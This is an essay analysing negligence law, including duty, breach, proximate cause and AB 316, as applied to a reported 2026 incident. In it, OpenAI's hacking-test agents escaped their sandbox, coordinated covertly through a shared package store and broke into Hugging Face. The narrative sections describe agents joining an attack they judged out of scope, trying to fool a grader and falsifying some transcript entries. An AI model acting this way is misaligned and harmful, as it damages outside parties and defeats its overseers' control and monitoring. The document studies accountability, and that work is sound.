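# Foreseeable Hacking by Frontier AI Models and the Standard of Care in Testing Them

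## The July 2026 attack and the elements of negligence

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well some of its AI models could hack. During the tests, models escaped the computing environment OpenAI had built to hold them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

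OpenAI describes the same events differently. Its technical report of 26 August attributes the models' behavior to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": test tasks that were impossible to solve, models that kept going for a very long time, and messages between models that pulled them away from their assigned goal. OpenAI has also argued that the suit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

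These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a rare combination can consist of parts that were each quite predictable. OpenAI also wrote its phrase months before the suit, in a chapter about why the models misbehaved, so it is an engineering explanation that serves as a legal defense only by extension. Whether it works as a defense depends on exactly what a careful company had to foresee.

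### Why OpenAI was running the test

OpenAI was running a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do at its best. Developers run such tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, before deciding whether and how to release them. In a hacking test, the model works as an agent, pursuing a task by itself over many steps with software tools. OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent gets a target program with a specified weakness and must use that weakness to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded.

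Models sold to the public come with safeguards, meaning training, filters and monitoring intended to stop them from doing harm. OpenAI's filters would block ExploitGym tasks, so a score with the filters on would mostly measure the filters, not the model's ability. OpenAI turned them off to estimate the model's full ability and then decide what protection a released version would need.

That reasoning justifies removing anything that would distort the measurement, but it does not obviously justify watching the test less closely, since a monitor that only reads an agent's actions does not affect the score.

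With the filters off, most of the protection has to come from the sandbox, a computing environment designed to keep a model's actions from reaching outside systems. OpenAI's sandboxes gave the agents no direct internet access in these tests. But the agents needed ordinary software packages to do their work, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal store that many agents shared, which sat between the sandboxes and the internet.

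OpenAI says its controls were meant to address risks including uncontrolled outbound network activity, and that they balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. So the company had considered that a model might reach systems it should not. The remaining dispute is about how determined and skilled an attempt it should have planned for.

### From 8 to 21 July

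OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, after a short pause to deal with an earlier compromise of the package store, and launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel. Two models took part in the attack that followed. One was an internal research model, trained for persistence and for working with other agents, which OpenAI never meant to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running here with its hacking filters off.

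The most detailed account of the agents' conduct comes from outside OpenAI. METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

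Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet through the package store. Later that day they found that they could also use the store to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data. That afternoon they ran their own commands on it, and within 13 hours of the first command they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face machines. By the end, according to OpenAI, they had run code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets on Hugging Face's live platform, taken credentials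 and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part.

OpenAI (2026), in its first public statement, said that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how to fool an automated grader they believed would check their work. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing any of the hacking. In their written reasoning, however, they assumed that the grader would read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool it. As far as the reviewers could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have just handed in the flags.

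The impossible tasks played a large part in the attack. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's own trials, 198 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. After the attack began, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined it, even though they wrote in their reasoning that it was out of scope.

OpenAI is not known to have decided to end the attack. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the work. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them but do not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Three days later, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) publicly described an intrusion that Hugging Face had detected itself and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from end to end. The disclosure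 did not name OpenAI as the source.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and staff began shutting the test down about five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its clean-up, which led the two companies to realize that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July, ten days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

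California's Attorney General and OpenAI already disagree about who discovered what. The Attorney General alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI said in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Neither version quite matches the later, fuller chronology. OpenAI's alarm went off first, but over a different break-in, and it took information from Hugging Face to link the July attack to OpenAI's tests.

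### What the outside review covered

The METR and Redwood investigation is the best independent evidence available, but it leaves out most of what a court would want to know about OpenAI's care. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern.

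The review also had limits within that scope. OpenAI supplied the data, around 1,300 agent transcripts and the contents of the message board, and the reviewers could not run the research model themselves. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the reviewers found was a small and obvious trial. Because there was so much material, the reviewers gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they caught it making errors.

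As for independence, Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flag. They also admit they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting reviewers, but they stand by their findings.

I trust the review on the sequence of events and the rough numbers. But the main evidence so far on whether OpenAI was careful is the company's own account and the allegations of the state suing it.

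### What a negligence claim requires

California is suing under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, not for negligence. Negligence still matters because American courts have worked out what people must foresee and how careful they must be mainly in negligence cases, and because an injured company might bring a negligence claim.

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi 2024) lists the usual elements of negligence: duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and injury. The claimant has to show that their case is more likely than not to be true. Suppose a driver reads a text message, runs a red light and knocks down a cyclist.

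- Duty: drivers owe care to other people on the road.
- Breach: a reasonable driver would have watched the road and stopped.
- Factual cause: if the driver had stopped, the cyclist would have ridden on unhurt.
- Proximate cause: a collision is just the kind of result that makes running a red light dangerous. This element rules out harm that is too remote or too unforeseeable to pin on the driver.
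- Harm: the cyclist has a broken leg.

All five elements are required. If the driver runs the light and hits nobody, the police may write a ticket, but there is no negligence claim.

Duty may be the easiest element to establish against OpenAI. Choi notes that modern courts tend to frame it broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and that defendants usually don't contest it. The parties could still dispute which outsiders the duty protects.

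Most of the disputed facts bear on breach. One question is whether it was reasonable to let so many agents share one package store. Another is whether someone should have been watching closely enough to notice 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages for days. The Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, "with the benefit of hindsight". That qualification matters because breach depends on what a reasonable company would have done with what it knew, or should have known, at the time.

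Two of OpenAI's own findings could help its opponents argue factual cause. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that models can become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when they run with the instructions and software setup of the public ChatGPT product. Both figures are estimates OpenAI made after the fact. An alert also prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and in late June responders traced a warning to this same test and let the test continue.

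The "confluence" argument also bears on breach, but it fits best under proximate cause, where Choi's reading of tort law counts against it. According to Choi, the precise manner of an injury is unimportant if the defendant should have foreseen its general nature. On that view, the developer did not have to foresee a message board or a hunt for clues about an imaginary grader, if it should have foreseen that a model under test could break into someone else's computers. Choi also gives little weight to the idea that the model is an independent actor whose choices break the causal chain between developer and victim. This is one scholar's reading of general tort rules, written two years before the attack, and a court could define the risk more narrowly.

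The remaining element is harm. Hugging Face reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. An intrusion like this costs money to investigate and repair but causes no bodily injury. Choi notes that courts often dismiss claims for purely economic loss, with data breaches as a notable exception.

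### Three questions inside one word

In this dispute, the word "foreseeable" lumps together three separate conditions. For OpenAI's test to hurt Hugging Face, the models had to be able to hack real systems, use that ability against their own sandbox, and cause damage outside it. Evidence about one condition may be nearly worthless for judging whether the others were foreseeable.

The first question is whether a reasonable developer would have expected models in July 2026 to be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems. Past test scores are the obvious evidence. OpenAI's position is somewhat awkward because it ran the test on the premise that this ability might be high, although developers run tests because they do not already know the results.

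A break-out is an event in which a model under training or test acts on systems outside its permitted environment. A model can be an excellent hacker without breaking out, so whether a break-out was foreseeable depends on how models had behaved before and how well the sandbox would withstand an agent trying to leave. All three parts of OpenAI's "confluence" bear on this question, because they explain why the agents strayed but not why they were skilled enough to succeed.

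Harm to outsiders is a further step beyond a break-out. The first outside page that the agents reached on 8 July was a public bug-tracking page for an open-source project. If the break-out had ended there, nobody would have had grounds to sue. Three days later, the agents were running commands on another company's servers. A developer might reasonably have expected the break-out but not the intrusion into those servers, or might have had good reason to expect that an agent built for hacking would keep hacking once it was online with an unsolved hacking task.

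## What "foreseeable" means in negligence law

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have taken that kind of harm into account beforehand. It does not have to be likely. Most houses never burn down, but a court would readily call a house fire foreseeable. The defendant also does not have to have thought of the harm, as long as a reasonable person would have.

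In a negligence case, courts ask about foreseeability when they decide duty, breach and proximate cause. The question differs for each element, so a company can lose the foreseeability argument on one and win it on another.

### Duty, breach and proximate cause

In February 2004, a truck driver for the supermarket chain Ralphs pulled off a California freeway to eat a snack. He stopped about 16 feet from the nearest traffic lane, in a spot marked "Emergency Parking Only". Adelelmo Cabral, who had probably fallen asleep or ill at the wheel, veered off the road, hit the back of the trailer and died. A jury put 90% of the fault on Cabral and 10% on the truck driver, so Ralphs owed Cabral's widow about $475,000. An appeal court threw out the verdict because it thought such a collision was too remote for Ralphs to owe Cabral any duty.

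In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), the Supreme Court of California reversed that decision. Everyone in California owes others ordinary care by default, and judges make exceptions only for whole categories of conduct, and only when public policy clearly supports an exception. To decide whether there is a duty, the judge therefore asks whether stopping beside a freeway is the sort of thing that leads to collisions. The judge leaves out the 16 feet, the sign and the reason Cabral left the road, because weighing those details is the jury's job. The jury considers them when it decides breach, looking at how foreseeable an injury was from what this driver did that evening.

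A proximate cause analysis starts with the injury and works back to the defendant's conduct. The court found the link between the driver's conduct and the injury close enough because the driver had created "a risk of precisely the type of event that occurred".

| Element | Question in *Cabral* | Same question about OpenAI's test | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Can stopping beside a freeway lead to collisions? | Can testing hacking agents lead to intrusions into other people's computers? | Judge |
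| Breach | Was it careless to stop here for a snack? | Was it careless to run these models in this sandbox, with this monitoring, given what OpenAI knew or should have known? | Jury |
| Proximate cause | Was this crash the kind of event that made stopping dangerous? | Was the Hugging Face intrusion the kind of event that made the test dangerous? | Jury, though some judges treat it as part of duty |

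Proving that a harm was clearly foreseeable does not prove breach. The Supreme Court of California pointed out that a truck on the shoulder is just as likely to be in someone's way if the driver stopped for an emergency. An emergency justifies that risk, but stopping for a snack may not. By the same logic, a developer could foresee a break-out and still be right to run the test, if it had a good enough reason and took adequate precautions. Even if California proves that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", it will still have to address OpenAI's reasons for testing.

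### Foreseeable harm, unforeseeable accident

In November 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in to explore. A lamp fell down the hole and broke, some of the paraffin vaporized, and the flame set off an explosion. The younger boy suffered severe burns. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected the lamp to explode.

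The Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim. Lord Clyde reasoned that nobody could be blamed for taking no precautions against such an unlikely "combination of circumstances", a phrase very close to OpenAI's "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected that reasoning in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). It held that burns were a foreseeable result of leaving children alone with paraffin lamps, and that it made no difference that these burns came from an explosion. Lord Reid called the lamp "a known source of danger" and said it was no defense that the lamp had "behaved in an unpredictable way".

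An unusual combination of circumstances does sometimes excuse a defendant. In *Woods v. Duncan*, a 1946 case about deaths aboard a submarine, Viscount Simon ruled for the defendants because of what the Privy Council later called an "extraordinary and unforeseeable combination of circumstances" in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961).

That 1961 decision, usually known as *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)*, is the classic authority for the rule that the kind of harm must be foreseeable. According to Open Casebook's *Wagon Mound No. 1*, a ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into the water. Molten metal from welding on a wharf ignited cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire damaged the wharf and two ships. The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The oil had also clogged the wharf's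 slipways, which was foreseeable. But the Privy Council, a London court hearing an appeal from Australia, held that this did not make the defendant liable for the fire. Likewise, if the only foreseeable result of a weak sandbox were a crashed package store, OpenAI's carelessness about crashes would not make it liable for a break-in.

The most useful precedent for OpenAI from this period is probably the England and Wales Court of Appeal's decision in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). Someone knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten chemicals at 800°C, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a worker. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for over 20 years without anyone suspecting that they reacted this way, and two men had moved closer to look into the bath. The worker argued that a splash was foreseeable and that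 this was just a bigger splash. The judges disagreed and overturned his £150 award.

A hacking agent looks more like the lamp than the cover. Nobody had reason to be wary of the cover, whereas OpenAI sandboxed its agents because it thought they might reach systems they should not. In *Doughty*, however, the court treated two ways of being burned by the same hot liquid as different kinds of harm. To rely on *Doughty*, OpenAI would have to persuade a court that the agents' collective behavior was a new danger rather than an old one in an unusual form.

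The owners of the two ships damaged in the oil fire also sued, and they won. According to Open Casebook's *Wagon Mound No. 2*, the trial judge found that the Wagon Mound's officers would have seen fire as a possibility, but only "in very exceptional circumstances". The Privy Council held that this was enough in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty* (1966). Lord Reid said that a reasonable person would neglect a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The extracts in *The Wagon Mound No.2* show that the ship's engineer probably ought to have known that oil like this had caught fire on water before, and that stopping the leak would have been easy. The earlier case concerned the same fire, but the court heard different evidence about what a competent engineer would have known.

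For a developer, this means that the rarity of a real risk is a weak defense if the risk was cheap to reduce. These British and Australian decisions do not bind a court in California, but American law has a similar principle.

### Who gets to describe the accident

Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American tort law, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. This helps because, in all these cases, whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how you describe what happened.

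Whether an accident was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Nearly every accident is foreseeable if the description is as vague as "something goes wrong with a computer", and enough detail makes any accident unforeseeable. Suppose California's lawyers ask whether OpenAI should have foreseen that "a model under test hacks an outside company". That sounds easy to foresee, at least if earlier tests and incidents pointed that way. OpenAI's lawyers might instead ask whether it should have foreseen that "agents use an unknown flaw to leave their sandbox and search another company's servers for test answers", which hardly anyone would have predicted.

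California courts have resisted very narrow descriptions of the risk, at least when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care. In one case, the defendant said it could not have foreseen a driver hitting someone who stood "four feet inside the fog line". The court rejected this as an "ultra-specific" way to define the risk, and the Supreme Court of California later cited the case with approval.

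Section 29 gives a court a firmer basis for its decision than taste, because the court asks what made the act careless. Suppose a jury decides that OpenAI was careless to let unfiltered hacking agents share a route to the internet. That was careless because the agents might attack other people's computers, so the Hugging Face intrusion falls squarely within the risk. It does not matter whether the agents wanted test answers or clues about a grader.

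But suppose the jury decides that the careless act was setting 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, without checking that they could be solved. The obvious risks of that are wasted computing and a misleading score. An attack on another company would fall outside those risks, unless OpenAI had reason to know that impossible tasks lead agents to look for ways around them. So whether the harm counts as foreseeable could depend on which mistake the claimant complains about.

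Lawyers also disagree about who should decide this question. The Supreme Court of California called it debatable whether the judge should decide it as a matter of duty or the jury as a matter of causation, and noted that the commentary to section 29 mostly favors juries. The choice matters because a judge who finds no duty can end a case before any jury hears it.

### The agent's own decision

OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and then joined it. So one could argue that the agents' decision, rather than OpenAI's test, caused the harm. In law, an event that cuts off the original wrongdoer's liability in this way is a superseding cause.

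An intervening act usually does not break the chain of causation if the defendant should have foreseen it. The Privy Council said it would be wrong for a defendant to escape liability, however indirect the damage, if he could reasonably have foreseen the intervening events that led to it. California courts apply the same rule. In *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001), an officer pulled a car over into the median of a freeway, and a pickup drifted out of its lane and hit it. The pickup driver's negligence did not excuse the officer, because an inattentive driver was one of the main dangers the officer was supposed to guard against. Even a deliberate crime does not always break the chain. *Delgado v. Trax Bar & Grill* concerned the duty of businesses to take precautions against foreseeable criminal acts by third parties.

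Courts have limited liability where the defendant only created the circumstances for someone else's bad driving. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a woman left her car unlocked with the key in the ignition, and a thief took it and injured someone by driving carelessly. She was not liable. In *Bryant v. Glastetter* (1995), police arrested a drunk driver, and a passing vehicle later killed the tow-truck driver who came to remove her car. The court found the death too indirectly connected to her drunk driving.

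I think the break-out is very different from the car theft in *Richards*. That case rests on the principle that people do not normally have to control what other people do, but OpenAI itself launched its agents, gave them tools, set them hacking tasks and could switch them off. As Choi argues, even if a model's behavior is truly unpredictable, its developer is still responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls.

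Treating the agents as people would not help OpenAI much either. Their reaching outside systems was one of the risks the sandbox was meant to contain, so the reasoning in *Lugtu* applies. The boy in *Hughes* also made his own decisions, and Lord Morris held that the Post Office could not escape liability just because it could not have predicted how he would play.

The argument is stronger for the humans involved. Some Hugging Face users had left their login credentials exposed online, and the agents used them. In California, though, such carelessness often reduces a defendant's share of the blame without ending the claim. Ralphs, for example, still had to pay damages even though Cabral was 90% at fault for his own death.

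### What AB 316 rules out

California has also dealt with the autonomy argument by statute. AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, took effect in January 2026, six months before the attack. Under it, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They may still present other defenses, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault.

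In a case covered by the section, OpenAI could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected models to do this, but not that it isn't responsible because the models acted by themselves. Both arguments would draw on the same transcripts, and a judge might have to decide which one an expert witness is really making.

Legislators added the second half of the section late, on 2 September 2025, as a clarification, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, had objected that the bill might keep out any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) had replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element and that defendants could still answer with relevant evidence.

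Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). I agree that it is simple, but I am less sure that it is powerful, because the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the argument it bans. The committee's example was Air Canada, which unsuccessfully argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity".

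The section would fit a lawsuit by Hugging Face well, but it fits California's own suit less well because the state would have to show that the harm was "to the plaintiff". Hugging Face's chief, Clement Delangue, said at the end of July that the company would not sue for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

### Judging the risk after the event

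All these tests depend on what a reasonable person would have thought beforehand, but judges and juries apply them afterwards. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured how much hindsight changes the result.

Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates watched a half-hour slide show, with recorded testimony, about a city that had built a drawbridge. An operator could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river in winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1 million in damage, so the students were told that hiring an operator made sense only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

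- One group saw a planning hearing and decided whether to hire the operator. Only 24% (6 of 25) said yes.
- Another group saw a trial. The city had not hired an operator, there had been a flood, and a bakery was suing. The judge told participants to use only the information available when the city made its decision. Even so, 57.7% (15 of 26) found the city liable.
- The last group saw the same trial with extra warnings about hindsight and a request to imagine how things could have turned out differently. This barely helped: 56.0% (14 of 25) found the city liable.

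The evidence was practically the same each time. The people who knew about the flood also gave higher estimates of how likely it had been.

This was a small study of students who decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. It also left out the plaintiff's burden of proof, which may have widened the gap, and people may approach a trial differently from a planning meeting. A better warning might also work. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reports promising results from an instruction given to jurors at the start. Still, a swing of more than 30 percentage points is large enough to worry about.

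The outcome is still relevant. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that the fact that something happened can be evidence of how likely it was. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board joined the attack, which suggests that the behavior was not a fluke under those conditions. This is evidence of how big the risk was, but not of whether OpenAI could have known about it. The best evidence of what OpenAI could have known is whatever it had seen or could have read before its agents got out on 8 July. OpenAI's report and California's complaint both came later, and each side had an interest in how predictable the attack looked.

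### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories, Ash and Birch, run the same hacking test on the same day, with the same model and identical sandboxes. At both, agents break out and enter a stranger's servers. The only difference is that two months earlier, Ash had seen an agent escape from a similar sandbox and load a public web page. That escape hurt nobody, and Ash made no changes afterward.

The two laboratories are in the same position on duty, because running hacking tests is the same category of conduct whoever does it. The same is true of proximate cause, at least if their carelessness lay in the weak sandbox. They differ on breach because Ash actually knew of the danger. Like the ship's engineer who should have known that oil had burned on water before, it needs a good reason for doing nothing.

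Birch's case depends on constructive knowledge, which is knowledge the law attributes to a firm because it should have found out. If Ash published its incident where people who run such tests would see it, Birch is not much better off than Ash. If Ash kept it secret and nobody else had reported anything similar, Birch looks more like the factory in *Doughty*. If Birch had a break-out of its own but missed it because it kept no logs, a court could still hold that it should have known, because otherwise the law would reward laboratories for not monitoring their tests.

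But jurors who know that Birch's agents broke into someone's servers may well feel that Birch should have foreseen the break-in, even if they would have approved the test the day before it ran.

Suppose that Ash did respond to the earlier escape. It found the hole, closed it and restarted the test, and the agents got out through a different hole. Ash did what it should have if the earlier escape was a warning about that one hole, but closing it was not enough if the escape was a warning that these agents look for holes. OpenAI could face much the same question about the earlier compromise of its package store.

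## Whether earlier evaluations predicted the rise in hacking ability

By July 2026, developers, academics and the British government had spent years measuring how well AI models hack and had published many of the results. Scores had risen from almost nothing to the top of several tests. Even a laboratory that had never had an incident could therefore have read a lot about what its agents might do to a real system. But most of the tests were easier than breaking into a defended company, and models kept beating the forecasts.

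### What the tests measured

Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and use a weakness in a small practice system to get a hidden flag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a set that runs from beginner to expert level. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of 2024 could barely complete beginner tasks, and no model completed an expert task before April 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's new Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time.

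Scores for OpenAI's models also rose abruptly. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI later assembled a harder set of 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack, scored 96.7% on that set, according to its system card, OpenAI's published account of the model's abilities and risks.

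Capture-the-flag challenges test separate skills along a prepared route. Other tests use weaknesses from real software:

- CVE-Bench has 40 web applications with known weaknesses. OpenAI runs 34 of them and doesn't tell the model what the weakness is. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex 90%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).
- CyberGym has 1,507 past weaknesses. The model reads a description of one and has to write an input that crashes the program. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives scores from June 2026 of 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.
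- ExploitGym starts roughly where CyberGym stops. The model gets an input that already triggers the weakness and has to turn it into a working attack.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, ran seven models on all 898 tasks, with safety filters off and two hours per task. A task counted as solved only if the agent captured the flag through the specified weakness, which another AI model judged. Four of the results show how quickly the leading models pulled away:

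| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the specified weakness | Still worked with standard defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |

GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210 flags without using the specified weakness. Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally it rejected the specified weakness as useless and searched the program for a new one. Anyone who read the paper before the July attack could learn that these models found weaknesses nobody had pointed out, without being asked.

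AISI also built simulated company networks. One of them, "The Last Ones," involves a 32-step attack, from initial reconnaissance to full control, that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts within weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol later completed it in 7 of 10. These agents had an easier job than a real intruder because they started with access to the network, nobody defended it, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm.

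The test closest to a real break-in is probably FrontierCyber, from the security company Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that models face real off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses or predefined way in. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. Those rates are low, but the successes included serious zero-days (weaknesses unknown to the product's maker) in a widely used database and a common mobile operating system.

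To show a trend, researchers often convert results into a time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the institute expected to succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

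Estimates of the growth rate differ, but all are very high. In June 2025, Peters (2025) put the best models' 50% success horizon at six minutes, doubling about every five months. AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and revised it to 4.7 months in February 2026. The research firm Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and a 50% horizon of about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

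### What the developers expected

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability under the Preparedness Framework, its own policy on dangerous abilities. A "High" model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A "Critical" model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

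OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, published on 18 November 2025, rated the model below the High threshold but said the company expected models to reach that threshold "in the near future". OpenAI repeated the warning in the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex.

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'". Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches High if it could develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or be of real help in complex, stealthy intrusions.

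That nearly describes the July attack. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts at least three previously unknown weaknesses in the attack, across both companies' systems. Epoch AI published it the day after OpenAI's announcement, so hindsight is a concern, but most of the test results it relies on are older than the attack. It concludes that the exact details would have been hard to predict, but that the ability was not surprising.

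On 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's tests. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. It later gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. When its agents reached the internet on 8 July, OpenAI had been treating its leading models as High for five months.

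These public ratings cover Sol but not the internal research model that ran most of the agents in the attack, because system cards accompany released models. This gap doesn't help OpenAI much, since the research model was the more capable of the two and OpenAI had better access to it than anyone else.

A rating also comes too late to inform the safeguards for the test that produces it. On 7 August, a month after the break-out, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in an upcoming model called Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days, and had already been running the model by then. A developer therefore has to choose its sandbox using a forecast, such as OpenAI's December statement.

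Anthropic also made a forecast when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. It estimated that a rival would need six to 18 months to release a comparable model. Less than a month later, Axios reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly level with Mythos Preview on AISI's tests. That comparison somewhat understated Anthropic's lead, because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview and the April version was considerably stronger. In July, however, GPT-5.6 Sol finished "The Last Ones" in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for the April version, so Anthropic's lead on that test had lasted about three months.

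### The case for predictability

The argument that developers could see this coming has three premises: hacking ability rose steadily, the trend was public, and developers were extrapolating it.

The evidence that ability rose steadily is good, at least up to April 2026. AISI's estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any single model. That estimate was also close to the 4.2 months AISI derived from METR's measurements on ordinary software tasks. The improvement was not confined to one company either. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains extended beyond a single model family.

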